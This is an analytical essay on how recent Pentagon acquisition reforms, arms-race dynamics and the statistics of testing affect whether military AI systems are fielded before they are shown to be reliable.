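For a report published in October 2026, GAO surveyed officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects about the responsible-AI principles that the department adopted in 2021. Four of the officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common these gaps are. Six of the ten officials also said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a sign of careful work.

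Principals sometimes contradict each other openly. In 2026 the White House chief of staff overruled the Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic from a National Security Agency contract, according to press reports summarised by The Cipher Brief. Such conflict can also make officials too slow. If five offices can each block a system and none will take responsibility for approving it, a manager's safest course is to keep consulting all five.

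### The reformers' case

Supporters of faster procurement argue that for decades the Pentagon punished officials for acting too soon and hardly ever for acting too late. Hegseth made this argument at the National War College on 7 November 2025, blaming "broken incentives" that rewarded officials for following the rules regardless of delays and cost overruns (Rev transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*).

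Hegseth's main example was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process by which the armed services agreed what a new system had to do. Approving a single requirements document often took more than 300 days. Dozens of reviewers had to sign off, and the instruction manual was 400 pages long. Hegseth argued that the threat had often changed by the time the reviewers finished.

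Officials with these incentives will keep testing even when an informed principal would field the system at once, and there is good reason to think that real officials give too little weight to the harm caused by delay. When a new weapon kills its own crew, investigators can identify the weapon and the person who approved it. But when soldiers die from enemy fire because a better weapon is still under review, investigators are unlikely to trace their deaths to a committee in Washington.

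Hegseth also mentioned the MRAP, a mine-resistant armoured truck that American troops needed urgently in Iraq. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, went around the normal process to get it to them. The case is a strong example of harmful delay but a weaker guide to AI. Engineers could explode a mine under an MRAP and see whether the hull held, but no test of a targeting model is as direct.

The Pentagon put the C-17 aircraft on probation in 1993, partly because of years of delays, so the claim that delay never brought any punishment is too strong. But the complaint is old and has support in both parties. Hegseth opened his speech with a passage taken almost word for word from Donald Rumsfeld's address of 10 September 2001, and then revealed its source. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, a commentary by acquisition specialists who favour the reforms, treats the bipartisan SPEED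 Act in Congress as part of the same push.

The Council on Foreign Relations article also argues that falling behind is now a much greater danger than overspending or introducing technology faster than the services can absorb it. Those were the main dangers when the United States had an unchallenged technological lead. It warns, however, that the reforms will fail if they undermine the testing that shows whether new capabilities work.

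### The November 2025 overhaul

Hegseth abolished the old requirements process and renamed the Defense Acquisition System the "Warfighting Acquisition System". The Department of War's release, *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*, lists three memoranda and a longer strategy as the basis of the changes. In the strategy, the department gives the whole acquisition system a "mandate to accept more risk" and calls for it to move from a culture of compliance to one of speed.

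Several of the changes directly affect the decision to field a system. Portfolio acquisition executives can waive technical standards that neither the law nor safety requires, and can trade performance against cost and delivery dates. Each portfolio gets a scorecard whose main measure is how long it takes to get weapons to soldiers. Hegseth also promised to reduce testing oversight that he considered excessive.

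He summed up the approach in the speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase wastes money or disappoints, and operational risk is the danger to troops in the field. This trade-off makes sense for some decisions. If the Pentagon pays three companies to build rival drones and discards two, it risks more money but is more likely to have a good drone when a war starts.

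Skipping a test, by contrast, has two opposing effects on operational risk. Soldiers get the drone earlier, which lowers the risk from having no drone, but more faults go undiscovered, which raises the risk from using one. Whether the total risk goes up or down depends on the same comparison of deaths from malfunction and deaths from delay.

Hegseth's other well-known phrase was the "85% solution", which he preferred to an unachievable perfect one that never leaves testing. The phrase could describe a drone that flies 85 kilometres when the requirement was 100, which may be very useful because its operators know the limit and can plan around it. It could also describe a model that identifies vehicles correctly 85 per cent of the time, which is harder to plan around because its operators don't know which identifications are wrong. Officials who wait may get 95 per cent in the autumn, and they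 seldom have to choose between 85 per cent now and a perfect system that never arrives.

The reforms do include some penalties for failure. Hegseth said there would be "real consequences" for unsuccessful missions, and he wants the department to keep tracking how many of its weapons are available and able to do their job. In the drone-defence example, his plans would raise the blame for both malfunction and delay. The blame for delay seems likely to rise more, because time to field will be much easier to measure than success in a war that may not happen.

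### The January 2026 AI strategy

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January goes further. Hegseth describes military AI as a race and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what its designers and users intend, so Hegseth is telling the department to treat delay as a greater risk than malfunction. The instruction applies to all the department's AI, without distinguishing office software from weapons.

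The best-known target is for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models from the leading laboratories. Hegseth directed the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Deployment within 30 days is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

The text requires only the ability to deploy a model within 30 days of its public release, so an official could still hold a particular model back. But a supplier that wants the contract has to promise to meet the 30-day deadline. If connecting a new model to classified networks takes three weeks, the department has nine days left to test it. The supplier also chooses the release date, so it decides when the 30 days begin.

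Hegseth's reason is that frontier models are becoming more capable and robust very quickly, so soldiers with last year's model may be using an inferior one. If a new model makes fewer mistakes in a given job, a long delay in deploying it also causes harm. But nobody can know whether it makes fewer mistakes in a particular military job without testing it in that job.

The strategy also uses money and rankings to encourage speed. The Chief Digital and AI Office must set measures of "deployment velocity" and report them every month. It will rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact, and additional funding for AI efforts will depend largely on their measured usage and effect on missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a budget review. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can also waive requirements that are not in law.

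Usage is a risky measure of success. Analysts might use a targeting model heavily because it is accurate, or because it is fast and their commander expects it. In the second case, heavy use could still win the project more money, even if the model made more errors than the method it replaced. Measuring the effect on missions should help if the department can tell a correct strike from a mistaken one, which is often difficult in wartime.

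Seven "pace-setting projects" were supposed to show results first. One concerns AI agents (software that can carry out a series of steps by itself) for tasks from planning campaigns to executing strikes. Another gives AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Each project had six months, until July 2026, to give its intended users a first demonstration.

The department missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' status, Kane and Chaudhry reported in August. The missed demonstration does not show that the department deployed anything too early, and it may even mean that project leaders refused to show something that did not work. But without a statement, Congress and the public cannot tell whether a project is being carefully delayed or is failing. Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of many old barriers to speed overdue, but they argue that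 the department lacks the staff and the means of evaluation that it now needs. They add that testing too briefly may even slow adoption, because soldiers will stop using a model whose failures surprise them.

### The autonomous warfare budget and command

The largest sign of political support for autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027. It asked Congress for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). The group, which succeeded an initiative called Replicator, is supposed to develop, test and field large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. Including other spending on drones and defences against them, the Pentagon requested about $74 billion.

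That is about 240 times the group's former annual budget. The money could pay for proper test ranges and enough drones to find faults before a war. It could also give officials far more than they can spend on good projects, which is the situation Liebman and Mahoney studied on a smaller scale.

Congress has had limited information to judge the request. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that Pentagon officials had said little about the group's progress and functions. At a hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs the responsible subcommittee, asked whether the rules for autonomous weapons were keeping up with the group's growth. She was worried about how fast the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries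 and lessons from the war with Iran.

At the end of September, it was still unclear how much of the money Congress would provide. The annual defence policy bill was pending, and on 30 September Hegseth was still urging Congress to pass a separate $350 billion package for defence, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. But senators had already helped push autonomous warfare forward by proposing a military command dedicated to it while working on the policy bill.

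Hegseth had promised a smaller, subordinate command in April, but in the speech of 30 September he announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, as Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Combatant commands normally direct operations, while the armed services recruit people and buy equipment. The new command would have "service-like authorities", so it could do some of both. Congress has to approve it, and the target date for setting it up is 1 October 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. In the meantime, Project Agincourt will bring military operators together with entrepreneurs and give units near the front more say over purchases.

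Putting buyers and users in the same organisation could reduce premature deployment. Operators who must rely on a drone in combat have strong reasons to report its faults, and under Agincourt they could report them directly to the engineers. But the command's stated purpose is to expand the use of autonomous systems across the armed forces. A commander with that task may find it hard to tell Congress that a system should be delayed.

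The command may also give programme managers more principals to satisfy. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will set up its own component of the command. A Navy manager could then receive different priorities from the Navy and the new command. If the two organisations disagree about whether a drone boat is ready, somebody will need clear authority to decide, and the Pentagon has not yet explained how the command will work with the services' existing programmes.

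## Does rivalry between states push armed forces to cut testing?

Officials who want to field a system quickly often argue that a foreign rival will otherwise have one first. If the rival is close to having autonomous drones, a general may prefer drones that sometimes fail to no drones at all. The rival's generals can reason the same way. Both armies may then field drones that are less reliable than either would have accepted if it had trusted the other to wait.

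Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to finish testing a weapon or cut the tests short. A state that fields the weapon first gains *g*, and its rival loses *g*. Cutting tests also costs a state *h* in extra failures. If both cut their tests, neither gets ahead and both still pay *h*. The first state's results are then:

| | Rival finishes testing | Rival cuts testing |
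|---|---|---|
| State finishes testing | 0 | −g |
| State cuts testing | g − h | −h |

If a state's gain from being first (*g*) is greater than the harm it suffers from its own failures (*h*), it does better by cutting tests whatever the other state does. Both states therefore cut, and each ends up with −*h* when both could have had 0. If *h* is greater than *g*, each does better by finishing its tests whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma and rivalry does not lead to premature deployment.

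At a summit on military AI in February 2026, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). He added that the speed of Russia and China made work on responsible use more urgent as well.

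### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution teams would give up to be the first to build a very powerful AI. It suggests that the model could also apply to other technological races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4. It beats a more careful team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.6, which scores 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The loser's extra caution does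 not reduce that risk, because the loser never finishes its project.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has added a risk of *ε* for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

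s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

with *s* never above 1. More rivals lower *s* because each team is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by taking a risk. More enmity lowers *s* because losing hurts more. A higher *μ* raises *s*, since skill then decides the race and cutting precautions gains a team little.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams are careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which also keeps its chance of success below s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected result is s(1 − e). The two are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken, so the leader has to be less careful when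 its rival is close.

The following chances of disaster come from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

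Knowledge of capabilities usually raises the chance of disaster, because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leading team that learns a rival is close. An exception is in the last row, where two teams with moderate enmity are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. More competitors can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong, careful team. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

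### Where the model fits military procurement

Some of the assumptions are reasonable for armed forces. Testing takes time that a rival can use, and rivals learn something about each other's progress from spies and public demonstrations. Enmity is often high. Many governments would rather have a weapon that fails badly than lose a war, so enmity may even be above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

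The winner-takes-all assumption fits much less well, because an army that gets its drones six months after its rival can still use them. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that military competition in AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. They concede that the makers of stealth aircraft have kept a lead for decades, which they attribute to factories and manufacturing skill that rivals cannot easily copy. So *g* is probably smaller for software than for hardware, but even a short lead could matter a lot if a war starts during it.

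In the model, a failed project is also worth nothing, whereas an unreliable weapon can still be very useful. For example, a cheap type of drone that hits only three targets in five may still be worth using. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if enemy machines made decisions faster than its own forces, "even if they're bad". The usefulness of unreliable weapons makes fielding them early more tempting, but also more often the right choice. Whether it is right depends partly on the kind of fault, since a drone that misses wastes only a little money, but one that mistakes friendly vehicles for the enemy's may be worse than no drone.

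Another difference is that only the winner's precautions matter in the model. In a real rivalry, both armies field their systems and each suffers from the faults in its own, which gives both a reason for caution. These faults usually harm an army's own soldiers and nearby civilians, and they may help the enemy. The main exception is an accident that starts or widens a war, which could harm both sides.

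The model shows how teams that would all prefer safety can end up in danger, but its percentages cannot be used to estimate the failure rates of real weapons. It also treats each team as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out suppliers and programme offices with interests of their own.

### Racing to spend and racing to skimp

People who speak of an "AI arms race" may mean that states are spending more and more, or that they are becoming less careful. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) rejects the claim about spending but takes the claim about care seriously.

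For the first, Scharre uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more rivals drive each other to increase military spending by more than 10 per cent a year, rather than the usual 4 or 5. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget, so Scharre concluded that there was no arms race (he gave a similar figure, about 1 per cent, in an interview with Rodriguez). The Pentagon's request of about $54 billion for autonomous warfare makes the 2020 figure look dated, although the two cover different things. To meet Wallace's definition, a rival's spending would also have to be rising quickly in response.

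States can race to skimp on safety without the increased spending of an arms race, because skipping a test saves money. Scharre thinks armed forces could probably manage the dangers of AI fairly well if they had no competitors. But if they want to field a system before a rival does, they may accept more risk, especially in wartime. They may also convince themselves that the risk is smaller than it is.

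A strong counterargument, which Scharre partly accepts, is that an army has to fight with what it buys, so it has its own reasons to want weapons that work. Military specifications often require equipment to survive harsher conditions than civilian products, even if that makes it larger or harder to use. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, say that armed forces want to learn how to use AI "safely and effectively", as they have done with earlier technologies. This argument implies that *h* is large in the prisoner's dilemma above.

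Armed forces tolerate accidents that few civilian employers would. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to combat, nearly a third of all deaths in the services. American submariners are an exception. They have a very low accident rate, which Scharre credits to rigorous procedures, while Soviet and Russian submariners have had a much higher rate. The two fleets were each other's rivals, so rivalry alone can't explain the difference. How an armed force organises its safety work seems to matter at least as much.

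### Looking for a test that rivalry cut short

The clearest example of skipped testing in Scharre's article has little to do with a foreign rival. The V-22 Osprey is an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. During its development, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. GAO attributed the missing tests to schedule pressure, and the programme manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

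Scharre's better example of rivalry changing what an army fielded is from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French progress with poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. This is evidence that fear of a rival can lead a state to use a weapon, but it isn't evidence about testing.

Officials and companies often talk about China. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy warned that other nations' investments threatened to erode the American military advantage. China had announced in 2017 that it would speed up the "intelligentisation" of its armed forces. Arbel and Tokson quote Republican and Democratic senators on the danger of falling behind China, and lobbyists who used the same argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. However, most of these remarks concern civilian regulation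 and are not calls to test weapons less.

The January 2026 strategy comes closer to linking rivalry with testing. In it, the Department of War talks of a race and orders the removal of "blockers" to a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the drafters saw testing itself as an obstacle, although the order, read literally, could mean making tests easier to run. The department also tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The strategy doesn't name China or order anyone to shorten a particular test, so it is evidence of pressure on testing but doesn't show that any testing decision changed.

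Goussac and Boulanin report that the war in Ukraine has shown that an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures, which gives armed forces a more specific reason to hurry. Suppose a drone's guidance software, if deployed now, would work for six months before enemy jamming defeats it, and more testing would take three months. If the enemy is improving its jamming anyway, the extra testing uses up half of the software's useful life. But if the enemy starts work on a countermeasure only after seeing the drone, the testing delays the six months of use without shortening them.

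Countermeasures also make old test results less useful. A drone that passed its tests against last spring's jamming may fail against this summer's, so an army at war needs frequent short tests more than one long one. In peacetime, the enemy has less opportunity to see and defeat a new system, so the argument for deploying quickly is weaker.

None of these cases shows a programme cutting a test of an AI system because of a rival's progress. That may be partly because such decisions are secret, and partly because motives are hard to separate. A manager who skips tests to meet a deadline will give the deadline as the reason, even if fear of China led a superior to set it. The claim that rivalry reduces testing is plausible, but it rests mostly on theory and on general statements by officials.

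### The declaration that the United States and China did not sign

Brekelmans spoke at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The summit produced a declaration, *Pathways to Action*, which is not legally binding. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing.

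Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed the declaration there, according to Dawn. More joined later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 countries in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The United States and China are not on the list. Ukraine joined even though it was fighting a war and had more reason than most countries to worry about restricting its own forces.

Rivalry alone cannot explain the two refusals, because the two powers were already military rivals when they endorsed earlier summit documents. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) records that both endorsed the 2023 document and that the United States also endorsed the one in 2024.

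The change in the American case came partly from a new administration that distrusts international rules. In November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two UN resolutions on the military use of AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In its *Explanation of vote* on one of them, the United States objected to a threat to national sovereignty and innovation and did not mention a rival. But it also welcomed discussion with other nations outside the UN, which the summit in Spain offered, so the objection does not explain why it stayed out of the declaration. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the White House also does not want global standards that Russia and China could shape. This motive is based on rivalry, but it concerns who writes the rules rather than how long armed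 forces test their systems.

In its official account, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China supports human control of weapons and promises not to enter an AI arms race, but gives no reason for declining to sign the declaration. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run *Beijing Daily*, suggested that China found the principles vague, feared that they would entrench Western technological dominance and wanted room to develop its own systems. He also thought that China and the United States both worried about others breaking the rules when nobody could verify compliance. That worry matches the prisoner's dilemma, but Jin's account is a journalist's interpretation.

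Horowitz and Kahn attribute the low number of signatures to wider political divisions, especially between the United States and Europe. Governments unsure of their future relations with Washington hesitated to commit. A refusal to sign is only weak evidence about testing, because a country can test its weapons thoroughly without signing, or sign and still test them badly.

### Warnings that a principal cannot check

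Rivalry could make the principal-agent problem worse even if it never changed what a fully informed government would do. A legislature deciding whether to allow more testing needs to know how many faults the tests would find and how much harm the delay would do. Testers can provide some evidence about faults, but the harm from delay depends heavily on what the rival state is doing, and evidence of that harm often comes from the officials and companies that want to deploy.

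In the race model, an exaggerated warning about an enemy's progress could double the chance of disaster. Suppose everyone's capability is known, *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead. A leading government that knew this could choose a safety level of 0.6. If a programme office overstates the enemy's progress and persuades the government that its lead is only 0.2, the government will accept a safety level of 0.2. The chance of disaster then rises from 40 to 80 per cent, even though the office has hidden no test results.

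Such a claim is difficult to disprove. The intelligence behind it is usually secret, and the rival may be hiding its weaknesses or its strengths. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that there are so many public statistics that a careful selection can support almost any story. Waiting may not settle the matter either, because if China fields no comparable system within two years, an official can say that the warning was wrong or that American speed discouraged the Chinese from trying.

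A supplier that cites the threat from China may sincerely believe in it and still profit from the decision to hurry. Arbel and Tokson warn that the idea of a race can put real pressure on AI laboratories or simply give them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Outsiders would struggle to tell which is happening, because a laboratory would make the same argument in both cases.

People inside the department are better placed to question a warning about an enemy system, but they may be punished for it. Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A tester who doubts that an enemy system is six months away might reasonably wonder whether saying so counts as blocking progress.

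Some warnings about a rival's progress will be true, and a legislature that ignored all of them would sometimes leave soldiers without weapons they needed. "We are in a race with China" is too vague to check, but the legislature can at least ask for a specific forecast, such as that a particular Chinese drone will enter service next year and defeat a particular American defence. It can then put that forecast to intelligence analysts whose budgets do not depend on the American programme.

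## Why is it hard to know whether a military AI system is ready?

Even if a government can forecast an enemy's progress well, it still needs to know how often its own system fails. The supplier usually knows more about this than the government does, partly because it takes many trials to show that a failure rate is low, and a poor system can easily do well in a few.

### How many trials are enough?

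Suppose a buyer wants 95 per cent confidence that a drone's software misidentifies vehicles less than 1 per cent of the time. Assume for now that the trials are representative of real use and independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in the next. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The buyer needs enough trials to bring that chance below 5 per cent:

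0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 trials if one failure is allowed. As a rough rule, the number of trials needed without a failure is three divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate.

| Failure rate the buyer wants to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a system with this rate passes 20 trials |
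|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 12% |
| 5% | 59 | 36% |
| 1% | 299 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 98% |

A test this strict also rejects good systems. Software that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A longer test that allowed a few failures would be more likely to pass such software, but soldiers might have to do without the system during the extra testing.

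The buyer learns much less from a short demonstration. As the table shows, a system that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 trials in a row. If the supplier privately runs three such demonstrations and shows only the best, the chance that the buyer sees no failures rises to 74 per cent (1 − 0.64³).

Suppose half the systems on the market fail in 1 per cent of trials and the other half fail in 5 per cent. If a supplier runs one demonstration of 20 trials and the system passes them all, the chance that it is one of the worse systems falls from 50 to about 30 per cent. If the supplier runs three such demonstrations and shows the buyer only the best, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 43 per cent. A buyer who doesn't know about the other two demonstrations will be too confident in the system, even though every trial it saw was genuine.

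### Trials that resemble one another

Real trials are seldom independent. A drone that makes ten passes over the same field on the same afternoon meets the same light, ground and vehicles each time. If its success depends entirely on the day's conditions, 300 passes over 30 days count as only 30 independent trials, which can rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 per cent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) addresses the same difficulty with self-driving cars, whose software makes many closely connected decisions, and calls the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best".

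If an assessor allows for the possibility that trial results are correlated, a few failures can help show that a system is reliable. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a statistical study, found that confidence in a reliability claim can eventually approach certainty when the record includes some failures. This is probably because an assessor can see whether the failures come singly or in clusters, which is impossible when there are none.

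IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a battle, a commander can expect to lose about ten. If they all share a fault that causes them to fail in one battle in a hundred, the average loss is still ten, but the commander loses all 1,000 in that one battle.

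### Conditions that nobody tested

Trials also have to be representative, and a battlefield has too many combinations of conditions to test them all. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number in the billions to trillions. Fifteen factors, such as light, rain, vegetation and the number of bystanders, give more than a billion combinations with only four settings each (4¹⁵). Testers can cover every pair of settings in a few dozen well-chosen trials, but those trials can miss a fault that appears only when three or more conditions occur together.

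With older equipment, testers can use physics to help predict performance in conditions they haven't tried. If armour stops a bullet at 100 metres, it will stop the same bullet at 200. Learned software may not allow such predictions. The guidebook gives the example of a car that might stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red, because its software has learned the colour of stop signs and not their shape.

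The failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose software fails 1 per cent of the time on dry ground and 30 per cent of the time in snow. If 2 per cent of the trials take place in snow, the overall failure rate is about 1.6 per cent. In a winter campaign with snow half the time, the rate would be 15.5 per cent.

An enemy will look for the conditions in which a system fails. Suppose a paint pattern that fools the software turns up by chance in one situation out of 10,000. A test with 299 random trials would miss it 97 per cent of the time, but an enemy who discovered it could paint every vehicle that way. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that pressure to beat China could cut testing short. He said troops would then discover the faults on the battlefield while the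 enemy worked to counter their systems. Testers can play the enemy, but they have to guess at its tactics. The Department of Defense cautions that realistic data on how adversaries would behave is unavailable, and that adversaries actively mislead American observers.

Rare failures are expensive to find. At $400,000 each, the price of a Stinger missile, 299 live firings would cost about $120 million. Simulated trials cost far less but often leave out the complexity of real warfare. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank study of how the Pentagon tests AI, recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. Validation matters because a shared simulator that modelled the enemy incorrectly would distort the results of every programme using it. CNAS also recommends that test-safety rules reflect the different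 risk to human life when a vehicle has no crew, which could make live testing more efficient.

### When the software changes

A test result applies to the version that was tested. If a supplier updates its model every month and the buyer wants 299 clean trials of each version, the buyer needs 3,588 clean trials a year. It would need fewer if earlier results still applied to new versions. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that carrying results over is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

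This may be too pessimistic for small changes. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that reuse earlier evidence on the assumption that the new version is an improvement. But the supplier may be the only party able to judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

Some systems change without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, to see whether the practices would work for AI agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. Testers usually treat a result as valid until someone declares a change to the system, but an agent with a memory changes as it works. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent keeps a picture of activity at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The picture mixes the agent's inferences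 with what the sensors observed, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

Richard and colleagues reasoned from public documents and did not test any agents. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of these problems.

### Testing the operator with the machine

Many military systems rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers seldom check whether this person does so, and often ignore the possibility that the person will overrule a correct answer. The paper warns that software that is 95 per cent reliable may perform worse in practice than software that is 90 per cent reliable if operators find its errors harder to correct.

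| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives the right answer | 95% | 90% |
| Operator corrects a wrong answer | 20% | 70% |
| Operator overrules a right answer | 2% | 1% |
| Operator and software together are right | 94.1% | 96.1% |

A buyer who tested only the software would choose system A. Testing software and operators together is harder because most systems will get a few dozen human participants at best, whereas software alone can run through thousands of cases overnight. Suppose testers plant one error in the software's recommendations and 29 operators all catch it. The buyer can then be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 10 per cent of operators would miss it. Operators in a test may also be more alert than they would be in the fifth month of a deployment.

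ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomy is most useful in the conditions where current models are most fragile and operators are most inclined to defer to them. When communications are cut, for example, a drone's ability to act alone is valuable, but there may be nobody who can stop it. Trials with a rested crew and a good radio link would be poor evidence of how the drone would perform on such a mission.

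A buyer also cannot learn much from how often operators approve a system's recommendations. Richard and colleagues note that approvals rise both when a system improves and when operators get used to approving. They want armed forces to record when operators reject a recommendation, and why.

*Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), a workshop report from ARLIS, a University of Maryland research centre, calls for a "readiness mindset". Testers would assess the person and machine as one system, in the setting where the two will work, instead of checking the machine against a list of required functions.

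Some faults can be found without trials, but mandatory safety reviews can miss them. The Department of Defense describes a team that studied an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory reviews but before the flight tests. The team examined how people and software could give the aircraft unsafe commands. It found 50 safety-critical issues that the reviews had missed, including unclear procedures for handing control between the human and the software, and the programme made 49 changes to its flight-test procedures.

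### Why readiness levels fit learned software badly

Technology readiness levels leave out most of these complications. The scale does not specify a failure rate, the number or variety of trials required, or how often the operator had to step in.

A demonstration covers only one version of a system in one place. A vehicle-recognition model that has reached technology readiness level 9 in the desert may be immature again in a forest or after an update, but the scale has no procedure for moving a technology back down.

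A single score is also not enough to judge software with many uses. Kane and Chaudhry report that, on a benchmark called HalluLens, leading language models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they invented answers up to 94 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but probably not equally well at every task.

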